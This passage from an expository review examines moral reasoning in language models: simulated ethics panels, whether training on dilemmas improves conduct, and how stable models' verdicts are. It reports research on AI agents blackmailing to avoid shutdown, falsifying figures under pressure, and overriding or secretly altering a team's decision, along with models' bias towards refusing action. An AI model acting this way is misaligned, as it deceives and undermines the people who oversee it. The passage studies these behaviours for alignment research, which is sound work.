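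The moderator therefore has a great deal of power, because it decides what the agents vote on and they cannot propose an alternative in the last round. A vague proposal may also be the easiest to accept. "Ruth should encourage honesty while respecting Paul's confidence" might win all three votes, and Ruth would still not know whether to call Helen. When the requests conflict, a proposal that addresses all of them has to be vague or give somebody less than they wanted. The four "no" votes in the first experiment came from debates where granting one party's request undermined another's interests. Those votes are probably the most useful part of the result, because they show a human reader where the conflict is.

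The stakeholder counts need similar caution. An answer about the lease that adds the landlord, the flour supplier and the customers scores higher than one that names only Helen, Paul and the staff, but it is not obviously better, and it could be worse if the additions distract from Helen. Cooper and Velásquez used no human raters, so nobody checked whether the extra parties mattered or whether the final decisions were wiser. (A later section discusses the problems with grading moral reasoning.) The experiments do show that a prompt can reliably make a model consider more people before it answers, which is a reasonable goal.

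### Caricatures and real people

Both systems assume that a model can speak for a view or a person it has been told to represent. This can fail when the model produces a caricature, which *CoMPosT* (2023) defines as a simulated persona whose answers make the subject easy to recognise and also exaggerate what is distinctive about it. Being recognisable is not a fault in itself, since a Kantian ought to sound different from a utilitarian.

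By this standard, ADEPT's deontologist is close to a caricature. It rejected the lottery on the grounds that giving an extra ticket to health workers and patients from deprived areas would deny equal respect. Zohny admits that a person in a real negotiation might be less rigid. The list of forbidden moves encourages this rigidity. W. D. Ross, whose theory MedEthEx drew on, was also a deontologist, but he counted preventing harm among our duties and thought it could outweigh a promise. A panel whose only deontologist is a strict Kantian would give Ruth a misleading idea of what deontologists believe about her case.

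Personas can also fail to stick to the view they are assigned. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, told three fairly small open models to reason as deontologists, utilitarians or virtue ethicists. They asked each model differently framed questions about the same situation and translated its answers into logic. Depending on the theory and the situation, up to 78% of the pairs of answers contradicted each other. Larger models may well do better, but ADEPT's consequentialist, which ran on a much stronger model, still changed its calculation when the other personas on the panel changed.

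The usual reply is that none of this matters much if the panel only prepares a decision that people will make. This is a good reply for the panel's arguments. A hospital's lawyer can check the legal arbiter's claim about English law, and the claim is worth checking even if no real judge talks like the persona. Checking is necessary because the care ethicist persona cited published studies inaccurately. A crude Kantian persona may still remind a committee of an objection it had forgotten.

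The reply is weaker when the panel also produces a verdict. Nokhiz and colleagues cite an experiment in which ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice changed people's judgements about trolley problems more than they realised. A committee that reads "the panel voted 4–2" or "all the stakeholders agreed" may give that result more weight than one model's opinion deserves. It would be safer to show the committee the arguments without the votes, after its members have written down their own views. Zohny did not test whether ADEPT helps committees make better decisions. He hopes to add live clinicians and ethicists to the panel.

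It also matters whether a persona represents a theory or a person. Anyone can correct a caricature of Kant by reading Kant, but a simulated patient or business partner may lead people to skip the simpler step of asking the real one. Zohny describes a different system, the Habermas Machine, in which a language model drafts a common statement from the opinions of real people, who then judge the draft. Their approval is evidence of what they want, unlike the approval of three simulated stakeholders. Cooper and Velásquez themselves say that such simulated agreement "is not stakeholder consent".

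Ruth can't ask Helen how she would feel about the broken promise without giving away the secret. A simulated Helen might be a useful substitute, as long as Ruth remembers that the answers don't come from Helen. Ruth has no such reason to simulate Paul, because she can ask him whether he has really made up his mind.

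## Does training on dilemmas and moral arguments improve a model's conduct?

Training changes the model itself, while a prompt or a panel affects one answer at a time. Training could therefore also affect what the model does when nobody has asked it an ethical question. Teachers once hoped that discussing dilemmas with children would similarly improve how they behaved outside those discussions.

### Dilemmas in the classroom

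The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg sorted moral reasoning into stages, from avoiding punishment, through keeping society's rules, to applying principles such as justice. The stage depends on a person's reasons, so two people at the same stage can reach opposite verdicts. In the late 1960s Kohlberg's student Moshe Blatt led discussions of dilemmas with schoolchildren, and many of them reasoned at a higher stage afterwards.

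*Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma, 1985) reviewed 55 studies of such teaching, with participants from junior high school students to adults. All the studies used the Defining Issues Test, in which people read a dilemma and choose which considerations from a list matter most. In Ruth's case, someone would score higher for choosing "whether a promise can oblige her to let a friend come to harm" than for choosing "whether Paul would find out". Programmes of dilemma discussion had a modest effect on scores.

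Character education, a much broader field, also seems to have a small effect. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Character Education Programs* (Brown, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) combined 214 studies with over 300,000 participants and found an average benefit of 0.24 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in a program would do better than about 59% of people who weren't in one, compared with 50% if the programs had no effect.

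People who pick better reasons from a list may not behave better. In 1980, Augusto Blasi reviewed the evidence on moral reasoning and behaviour and found that delinquent teenagers reasoned at a lower stage than other teenagers in 10 of 15 studies. But a difficult childhood could cause both delinquency and simpler reasoning, so these studies don't show that teaching teenagers to reason at a higher stage would prevent delinquency.

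Language models can also fail to act on their own moral judgments. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a scenario in which Dana, a hospital office worker, has to record the average wait for emergency patients. The true figure is 38 minutes, but the hospital gets a bonus if the figure is below 30, and Dana's job depends on the bonus. When OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, read about Dana as an observer, it consistently judged that she should enter the true figure. When it had to act as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

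Across the scenarios that passed the screening, about one time in five the model took the action it had judged wrong. It could reason before judging but had to choose its action with a single letter. That difference may explain part of the gap between its judgments and its actions, but it can't explain all of it, because the gap was smaller when Reblitz-Richardson removed the pressure from the stories and kept everything else the same.

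Later training seems to matter a great deal. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also had the gap, but the test detected none in Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same initial model. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to improve a model's conduct by training, though it doesn't show what the training should contain.

### Good conduct with and without reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that the reasons in the training examples matter more than the actions. They wanted to prevent misconduct like that of Claude Opus 4, which had threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair.

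The experiments used three tests, which check for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. In each test, the model works as an agent in a fictional organisation and can act by itself with tools such as email. It has a strong goal, and the scenario includes an unethical way to achieve that goal or avoid being shut down. The misconduct rate is the average across the three tests. Claude Sonnet 4, the model used in most of these experiments, started at 22%.

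Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests. They then collected a model's responses and kept about 10,000 in which it behaved well. Training on these examples reduced misconduct only to 15%, even though each one showed a model resisting a temptation similar to those in the tests.

They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, and removed those instructions before training. The best set of instructions told the model to think carefully about its role, admit uncertainty, avoid deception, keep to established rules and leave final decisions to people. The new responses contained more discussion of ethics. In one example, an agent could have falsified performance data to save itself from an unfair comparison. It explained why that would be dishonest and planned to object openly to the comparison method. Training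 on these responses reduced misconduct to about 3%.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

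(A token is a word or part of a word.)

The large fall from 15% to 3% may not be due to the reasons alone, because the extra instructions also told the model to be transparent and to defer to people. The new responses may therefore have shown better conduct as well as better explanations. For example, an agent that objects openly to an unfair test does more than one that just declines to cheat. A cleaner experiment would keep the actions identical and vary only the explanations.

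"Reasoning" here means the explanation the model gives in its answer. Kutasov and colleagues switched off the longer private reasoning that many models produce before they answer.

### Advice to other people

Another drawback of training on scenarios close to the test is that a good score may show only that the model has learned to recognise the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

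Kutasov and colleagues therefore tried examples in which the user, rather than the model, faces the dilemma. The user has a reasonable goal and could achieve it by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. For example, Ruth might ask whether to search Helen's desk while Helen is out, to see if the lease has a clause about leaving early. The model would explain why that is a bad way to protect a friend and suggest a better one.

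In one published example, a fictional security engineer at an electricity company asks Claude how much more the company should automate, because attackers are exploiting the time staff take to approve large defensive measures. Claude asks why an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers and suggests automating only measures that are easy to reverse. It doesn't give a number, and it leaves the decision to the people responsible for the network.

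Claude produced the examples in six steps:

1. Divide Anthropic's constitution for Claude into smaller sections.
2. Invent scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute about AI-generated content.
3. Draft the user's message.
4. Review the draft and improve it.
5. Answer the message, with instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Review the whole conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the answer to fit it better.

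Training on three million tokens of advice worked about as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues report at one point that misconduct fell to zero, but their comparison of pipeline versions implies a rate of about 1%. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older, broader set of automated tests.

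To find out which steps mattered, the researchers left some out. Without step 4, misconduct was 2%, which is within the margin of error. Without step 6, it was 19%, hardly better than the original 22%.

Training on advice about dilemmas therefore had little effect by itself. The answers from step 5 already gave such advice, and the model that wrote them had instructions to follow the constitution. Almost all of the improvement depended on the final rewrite. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning, but a rewrite can change the recommendation and the tone as well as the reasons. Separating these effects would require rewriting the reasons while keeping the recommendation fixed, and then doing the reverse.

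The advice and the tests also share a theme. Claude began by reading a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and picked out the relevant parts of the constitution. Although their subjects differ, a conversation about a power grid and a story about blackmail are both about whether a good goal justifies evading other people's control. The result is good evidence that a lesson about this can carry over from advice to action, but weaker evidence that practice with dilemmas improves conduct in general.

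### The constitution as reading material

Models can also learn from documents about the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about it, as well as stories in which AI systems behave well. They trained models on this material as they would on ordinary text, before training them in conversation.

Training on over 300 million tokens of documents, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A mixture with more emphasis on stories reduced it from 65% to 19%. The starting rates are higher than the 22% above, probably because they cover only blackmail and the models had received only generic training in conversation.

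Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, not blackmail. According to Kutasov and colleagues, a model whose safety training doesn't cover a situation falls back on what it learned from its pretraining text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, better stories work by changing the kind of character the model portrays, and the model need not become better at moral argument.

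Another result supports the same conclusion. Claude's earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of these exercises but left the users' requests unchanged. The models then improved faster on the misconduct tests, even though the tools were useless for the requests. Part of the original problem was therefore probably that the models were unfamiliar with acting with tools, rather than that they lacked moral reasons.

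In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic writes that it is "less interested in Claude's ethical theorizing" than in whether Claude knows how to act ethically in a particular context (reprinted in *Constitutional adapters*, 2026). Learning only to recite such a document would be useless. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that remembered it better also tended to behave better, so they were probably not just memorising it. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

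The improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. This is the most favourable case, because the later training rewarded the same conduct. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating.

### Has anyone else found this?

Anthropic tested its own models, with its own scenarios, on data that Claude wrote. The results may still be right, but independent tests are more important as a result.

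Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, whereas Claude Opus 4 blackmailed at rates of up to 96%. In an outside check, Cooper and Velásquez ran two published scenarios, one about blackmail and one about corporate espionage, on two Claude models and two models from other companies, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. None of the 48 runs ended in the harmful action. Cooper and Velásquez think current models reliably refuse these scenarios because the scenarios have been public for so long. A perfect score is therefore no longer much evidence for Anthropic's method in particular.

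Models still misbehave in newer scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI research agent has raised ethical objections to an experiment and the project's leader has decided to go ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, although it always told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them.

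Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would make models misbehave, so these rates don't show how often models misbehave in ordinary use, or which company's models are safest. But they do show that a model can stop using blackmail to protect itself and still override people for what it presents as a good cause. Telling the team is much better than deceiving them, but the agent still had no permission to intervene.

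The closest thing to a replication gives little support to the idea that reasons matter. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three short constitutions. (Roger works at Anthropic, so this isn't a fully independent check either.) All three had the same five rules, including honesty and avoiding harm. One gave no reasons, another stated that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived four of the rules from the fifth, which was to favour America. For example, the third told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

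The models learned to cite these reasons, but the type of reason made little difference to their results on tests of misconduct and honesty. This is a poor test of moral reasons, however, because damage to American technology, for example, is not the main reason to refuse to help a murderer. Khursheed and colleagues also cite a study by Li and colleagues in which explaining the values behind the rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them.

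Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded their models for breaking the rule against harm when a request was disguised in a particular way. The trained models learned to do this almost as well as the original model, but more slowly. In 92% of their harmful answers, the preceding reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. Training a model to respect a rule doesn't prevent it from learning to argue that the rule doesn't apply if later training rewards breaking it.

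### Rewarding the better argument

Anthropic's examples showed good conduct and good reasons together. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) at Google DeepMind tried rewarding good arguments without specifying the right conclusion. They started from the plausible idea that a model that argues well about dilemmas will also judge them well.

They took their dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A language model, Gemma-4 31B, found 185 candidates and translated each into logic, as a description of the situation, P, and two duties, D₁ and D₂. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true, then checked three things:

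- P and D₁ can both be true.
- P and D₂ can both be true.
- P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all be true.

In Ruth's case, suppose Helen will learn of Paul's plan only if Ruth warns her:

P: Helen knows if and only if Ruth warns her

D₁: Ruth does not warn Helen

D₂: Helen knows

Ruth can fulfil either duty but not both, so the case passes. If Paul might tell Helen himself, P becomes "Helen knows if and only if Ruth warns her or Paul tells her", and Ruth can fulfil both duties if Paul tells her. The solver would reject this version because a compromise exists.

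Of the 185 candidates, 156 passed. The solver checks only the translation, which may not be faithful to the novel. A sample translation in Gemma's instructions, about a man who steals bread for a starving child, would fail the check. It lists the theft among the facts of the situation, so the duty not to steal contradicts P. The check also treats the two duties as equally binding, so it can't represent the view that preventing serious harm matters more than keeping a promise, which is how most people would settle the case of Paul's blackouts.

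De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Gemma-4 4B. For each of five ethical theories, including Kant's and utilitarianism, the model wrote eight answers to each dilemma from that theory's viewpoint. The same model then judged all 28 pairs of the eight answers, each in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Unlike in a judged debate, no answer is written in reply to another, so no opponent points out what an argument leaves out.

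A formula by Rao and Kupper turns wins, losses and ties into a strength, s, for each argument. The probability that argument i beats argument j is

P(i beats j) = e^(sᵢ) ÷ (e^(sᵢ) + ν × e^(sⱼ))

The number ν is greater than 1 and leaves room for ties. If two arguments are equally strong, their strengths cancel out, and the probabilities are

P(i wins) = P(j wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + ν)

P(tie) = 1 − 2 ÷ (1 + ν) = (ν − 1) ÷ (ν + 1)

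For example, if ν = 1.5 and e^s is the same for both arguments, each has a 40% chance of winning and the chance of a tie is 20%. If ν were 1, each would have a 50% chance and there would be no ties. If ν = 1.5 and e^s is three times as large for the first argument as for the second, the first wins with probability 3 ÷ (3 + 1.5), or 67%, the second wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 4.5), or 18%, and the chance of a tie is 15%.

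The program estimates the strengths that fit the results of the comparisons, then adjusts them to discourage answers that are long for their group. Finally, it compares each answer's score, r, with the average of the other seven:

advantage = r − average of the other seven scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. No one checks whether an argument supports the right verdict. If an eloquent case for keeping quiet about the blackouts beats a clumsy case for reporting them, training makes the model more likely to argue for keeping quiet.

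### More decisive, but no wiser

The judge was reasonably good at picking the arguments people consider good. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested it on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated. When it picked the same argument regardless of which came first, it agreed with the human ratings 78.5% of the time, and 93.3% of the time when people's preference was strongest. It gave no stable answer for about a third of the pairs.

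After training, the model used "must" and "should" much more often, and "because", "though" and "even if" less often. This happened under all five theories, so the model had learned a confident style rather than a moral doctrine. The reward favoured words like "must" more than any other language feature the researchers measured.

The researchers then tested the model on benchmark questions it had not seen in training. They used MoralChoice to test whether the order of options affected its answers, ELEPHANT to test its replies to people asking for advice, and MORABLES to test it on fables.

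| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places, in ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent and more direct, but its judgement didn't improve. A model can give the same verdict however the options are ordered and still contradict itself by siding with whoever is asking. For example, if Ruth and Helen disagree about whether Ruth was right to keep quiet, the model might agree with each of them when she asks. A researcher who tested only the order of the options would see a lower flip rate, which would make the model look more trustworthy.

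These measures are not equally strong. The model itself scored whether its replies accepted the user's framing. When the larger Gemma scored the same replies, the rate was 54.3% before training, about ten times the model's own figure, and 58.6% after. The rate rose under both judges, but its level depends almost entirely on which one does the scoring. The drop on fables doesn't depend on a judge and is statistically clear, at 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8). But picking the moral of a fable is partly a reading exercise, and someone may do it well without being a good judge of a friend's dilemma.

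Consistency also improved without training. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave the original model four worked examples chosen to discourage order effects, its flip rate fell to 2.1%. Four examples chosen to discourage siding with the narrator reduced how often it did so to 26.8%, a much better result than training achieved, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of its replies instead of 5.2%.

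The trained model wasn't consistent in all of its tasks either. When it compared arguments as a judge, reversing their order changed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

The novels were not responsible for these results. A version trained on invented dilemmas, and another that also trained the model's private reasoning, became about as consistent as the main version, though both sided with the narrator more often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained each version only once, and no person graded the trained model's arguments. But all three versions showed the same pattern, so the results are less likely to be due to chance.

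### Why both results can be true

Anthropic found that including ethical reasoning in training examples greatly improved conduct, while Google DeepMind found that rewarding ethical arguments didn't improve judgement. These findings are compatible because the experiments trained models to do different things.

Anthropic's model learned by imitating answers whose content had already been checked. A filter removed answers in which the model described itself misbehaving, and where answers gave advice, Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution. A persuasive argument for blackmail would not have belonged in either set, but it could have won in Google DeepMind's tournament. The model in that tournament also had to argue about the same dilemma strictly as a Kantian and then strictly as a utilitarian. This gives it practice in defending an assigned position but doesn't teach it to prefer the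 better conclusion.

The principles therefore came from different sources. Anthropic used a document written by people, and most of the effect came from the final rewrite, which brought the answers closer to that document. The Gemma model had only the names of five theories and its own judgments of what made a good argument. Training could make it better at meeting that standard, but there was no outside check that could show the standard was wrong.

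The risk of an outside standard is that the model will follow it even where the standard is mistaken. When Reblitz-Richardson had OLMo-3 reason about the stakes before acting, it less often chose the action it had judged wrong. But reasoning also moved the model towards following a written rule in scenarios where doing so would harm someone who wasn't present. If a company's rules required an assistant to keep every confidence, more reasoning might make it more likely to keep quiet about Paul's blackouts.

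Model size may also matter. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Claude Sonnet 4, but it is almost certainly far larger than the Gemma model. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) suggests that rewarding moral reasoning in small models may change their language more than their behaviour. A larger model might have gained more from the tournament, but it might also have become better at producing arguments that it rates highly itself.

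The tests also measured different outcomes. Anthropic counted acts such as blackmail, which hardly anyone would defend, and its model started with plenty of room to improve. Google DeepMind measured how verdicts changed with the order of options, the narrator and the framing, mostly in situations where people might reasonably disagree. Claude Sonnet 4 might have become just as willing to side with the narrator after its training on advice, and the Gemma model might have become less likely to commit blackmail.

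Researchers could check this by giving each trained model the other team's tests. They could also rerun the tournament but let an argument win only if its conclusion fits a written set of principles. If the Gemma model then stopped siding with whoever told the story, the lack of such a standard was probably the main problem. If it only learned to say "must" about the approved conclusions, researchers could try a larger model next.

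## How stable are a language model's verdicts on dilemmas?

Google DeepMind's training more than halved how often a small model changed its verdict when two options swapped places. The order of the options is only one of many things that can affect an answer. A model's verdict on Ruth's case might change after:

- *repetition*, when someone asks exactly the same question again
- *rewording*, when someone tells the same story in other words or from another viewpoint
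- *a change of protocol*, when the story stays the same but the instructions differ, for example by asking for reasons before the verdict
- *counterargument*, when someone disputes the verdict and the model answers again

A model has no reason to change its verdict when a question is repeated, but it does when it is given a good counterargument. A model that never changed its verdict in response to good counterarguments would be perfectly stable but would judge dilemmas poorly.

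### Asking the same question again

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) introduced MoralChoice, an early attempt to measure how stable models' moral judgments are. Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 models clear-cut and ambiguous dilemmas, each with two options. Most models chose the common-sense option in the clear cases and were highly uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Most OpenAI and Anthropic models were confident in both kinds of case, but some of these models were very sensitive to how the question was posed.

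Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran a much larger test in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, all now out of date, judge 2,939 posts from the forum "Am I the Asshole". The forum and the five possible verdicts were the same as in their discussions between models.

For 200 of the posts, each model answered 15 times. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured the spread of the answers with *normalised entropy*:

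NE = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₅ ln p₅) ÷ ln 5

Each p is the share of answers that gave one of the five verdicts, and a verdict that never came up adds nothing. NE is 0 if all 15 answers agree, and 1 if each verdict comes up three times. Suppose a model blames Ruth 12 times and Paul 3 times. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so

NE = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ÷ ln 5 = 0.500 ÷ 1.609 = 0.31

The entropy score depends on the number of options. Scherrer and colleagues reported an average entropy of 0.7 for some models on ambiguous dilemmas. This reflects about the same stability as 0.31 does with more options, since both correspond to a split of roughly 80 to 20. With only two options, the entropy of an 80-to-20 split (0.500) is divided by ln 2 (0.693), which gives 0.72.

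The measure also doesn't show which verdicts the answers are split between. Twelve answers that blame Paul and three that blame nobody also give 0.31, although all 15 clear Ruth.

GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043, Claude 0.055, Qwen 0.093 and DeepSeek 0.157. A model would average 0.15, about the same as DeepSeek, if one of its 15 answers on every post differed from the other 14. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models all the posts three times, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict each time on 96.1% of them, and DeepSeek on 86.6%.

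These models therefore gave fairly stable verdicts when asked the same question repeatedly. When a model does split its answers, the two verdicts may really be tied, but someone who asks only once sees just one firm verdict.

### Telling the story differently

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite every post in 11 ways without changing the underlying conflict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them preserved the conflict. The four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post.

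| Change to the post | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Surface edit, such as different weather or one irrelevant sentence | 7.5% |
| Sentence meant to sway the reader, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Still told by the writer, but without the forum's jargon | 21.3% |
| Told in the third person, with the writer as "the main person" | 27.3% |

The last two rows are changes of viewpoint, and together they average 24.3%.

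Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard most of the flips after surface edits as noise, because the models also failed to give three matching verdicts on 8.3% of the original posts. But trivial edits probably did change some verdicts, because noise makes three runs disagree more often than it makes one new run differ from their majority. Suppose a model gives one of two verdicts on each post, and gives the less usual one 5% of the time. Three runs will disagree on about 14% of posts, but one new run will differ from the majority of those three on only about 6%. Noise alone should therefore produce a flip rate well below 8.3%. The effect of the edits is clearest for GPT-4.1, whose three runs disagreed on 3.9% of posts, while surface edits flipped its verdicts on 7.3%.

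The changes of viewpoint had a much larger effect, and 37.9% of the dilemmas withstood surface edits but flipped after a change of viewpoint. In the 21.3% row, however, the narrator stays the same, as when "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" becomes "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" The forum's jargon may lead a model to imitate its commenters. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also say they tailored the instructions to each format, which might explain some of the flips.

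Of the verdicts that changed after rewriting, 58% reversed whether the writer was to blame. The others changed less, for example from blaming the writer to blaming everyone. The share of reversals was 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen.

Sentences meant to sway the models sometimes had the opposite effect. In one post, a man tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he was at fault, three models switched to blaming him. Across all the posts, this kind of self-defence raised the share of verdicts against the writer by 1.9 percentage points, and adding that other people had criticised the writer raised it by 4.3 points.

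Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable, and verdicts that blamed everyone or no one were the least stable. (The published flip rates for each verdict are too high to fit the overall rate of 12.4%, so only their order is worth relying on.) Verdicts were also more likely to flip on posts where a model's 15 answers had varied. The predicted flip rate was 15–25% when the entropy of those answers was 0.05 and 35–55% when it was 0.4. A developer can therefore find some of the fragile cases just by asking the same question several times. But the correlation was only moderate, at 0.23 to 0.49 in the main text and somewhat higher in the abstract, so 15 matching answers don't guarantee that a verdict will stay the same when the dilemma is retold.

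### Changing the instructions

Under the standard instructions, models gave a verdict and then an explanation. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of the verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that developers use for standing instructions, changed 22.5% overall and 39% for GPT-4.1, even though GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when the same prompt was repeated. Across 1,200 original and rewritten posts, verdicts matched in only 67.6% of cases between protocols that required one of the listed verdicts.

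In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to affect models' moral answers. They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the protocol matters more than anything else they varied, but their comparison exaggerates its importance. They chose the 1,200 posts so that four verdicts appeared equally often. Among the original posts, over half of the verdicts blamed only the other party, and these verdicts are the most stable. A sample with a larger share of less stable verdicts will show more flips whatever a researcher changes.

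The researchers also gave the models the posts with no instructions. The models mostly responded with sympathy and practical advice, which another model, GPT-4.1-mini, translated into verdicts. The share that blamed only the writer fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21.0% of the responses contained no verdict. Some of this difference comes from the translation, since two people who did the same task agreed on the verdict for only 66.1% of responses. But ordinary users seldom ask a chatbot to choose from a list, so a test that forces a verdict may make a model look much sterner than it is with them.

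Longer deliberation didn't make verdicts stable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models that reason at length before answering: o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. The models' overall flip rate on the 1,200 posts was 19.4%, not far below the 22–28% that separated the structured protocols in the main experiment.

Three of these models output their reasoning traces. In 45.8% of 9,831 traces, the model checked its conclusion, for example by going back to the facts or reconsidering its first inclination. The three protocols produced the same verdict for 37.9% of the posts that prompted such checking under every protocol, compared with 76.2% of the posts that prompted none.

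Difficult posts probably cause both the checking and the disagreement, since when one model checked its conclusion on a post, the others did so 85.2% of the time. The link between the two therefore doesn't show that checking makes verdicts unstable. QwQ-32B's results are more worrying, because it checked most often and also had the highest flip rate, 22.9%. Its traces often went back and forth between verdicts with phrases like "but wait". To find out whether deliberation helps, researchers need to test the same model with and without it, as a study of yes-or-no questions did later in 2026.

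### Saying no and doing nothing

Some of the instability has a consistent direction. In their preprint *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) report that language models usually endorsed inaction over action in moral dilemmas, and that this bias was stronger than in a representative sample of 285 Americans. In a second study, with 490 people, all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so their decisions depended on how the researchers phrased the question. People had no such tendency. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases persisted in more realistic dilemmas, where the human participants showed neither.

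Researchers can distinguish a bias towards inaction from a view about the outcome by reversing what happens by default. Suppose Ruth has written an email warning Helen. In one version, the email is sent only if Ruth presses "send". In the other, it is sent at noon unless she cancels it. If a model's advice is based on a view that Helen should be warned, the model should tell Ruth to send the email in the first version and not to cancel it in the second. If the model tells her to do nothing in both, the default is determining its advice.

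*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) built 218 such pairs from MoralChoice's ambiguous dilemmas. Eight models, mostly small or old, chose inaction in both versions of 6% to 55% of the pairs. The larger model did so less often in all three model families where Lee and colleagues could compare sizes. Among five further models, the rate was 6% for GPT-4o, 12% for Grok 4.3, 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 22% for DeepSeek's chat model and 25% for GLM-4.6.

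These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas because Lee and colleagues kept only cases on which simulated followers of different moral theories disagreed. For the first eight models, the average rate was about 30% on these cases and 17% on a random selection. The questions were also worded so that doing nothing always meant answering "no", as in "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" and "Will you stop your friend from euthanizing the deer?", so a model that habitually says "no" would get the same score as one that prefers inaction.

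Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated several of these habits in ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. The method starts with opposite questions, such as "Do you approve of Ruth warning Helen?" and "Do you oppose Ruth warning Helen?" Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports the warning when doing so requires a "yes", and p₋ the probability when it requires a "no". Then

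leaning = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull = p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model answers "no" 80% of the time to both questions. It supports the warning with probability 0.2 on the first and 0.8 on the second, so its leaning is 0 and its pull is −0.6. Its answers reflect a tendency to say "no" rather than a view about Ruth. A researcher would record 80% opposition to the warning after asking only the first question, but 80% support after asking only the second.

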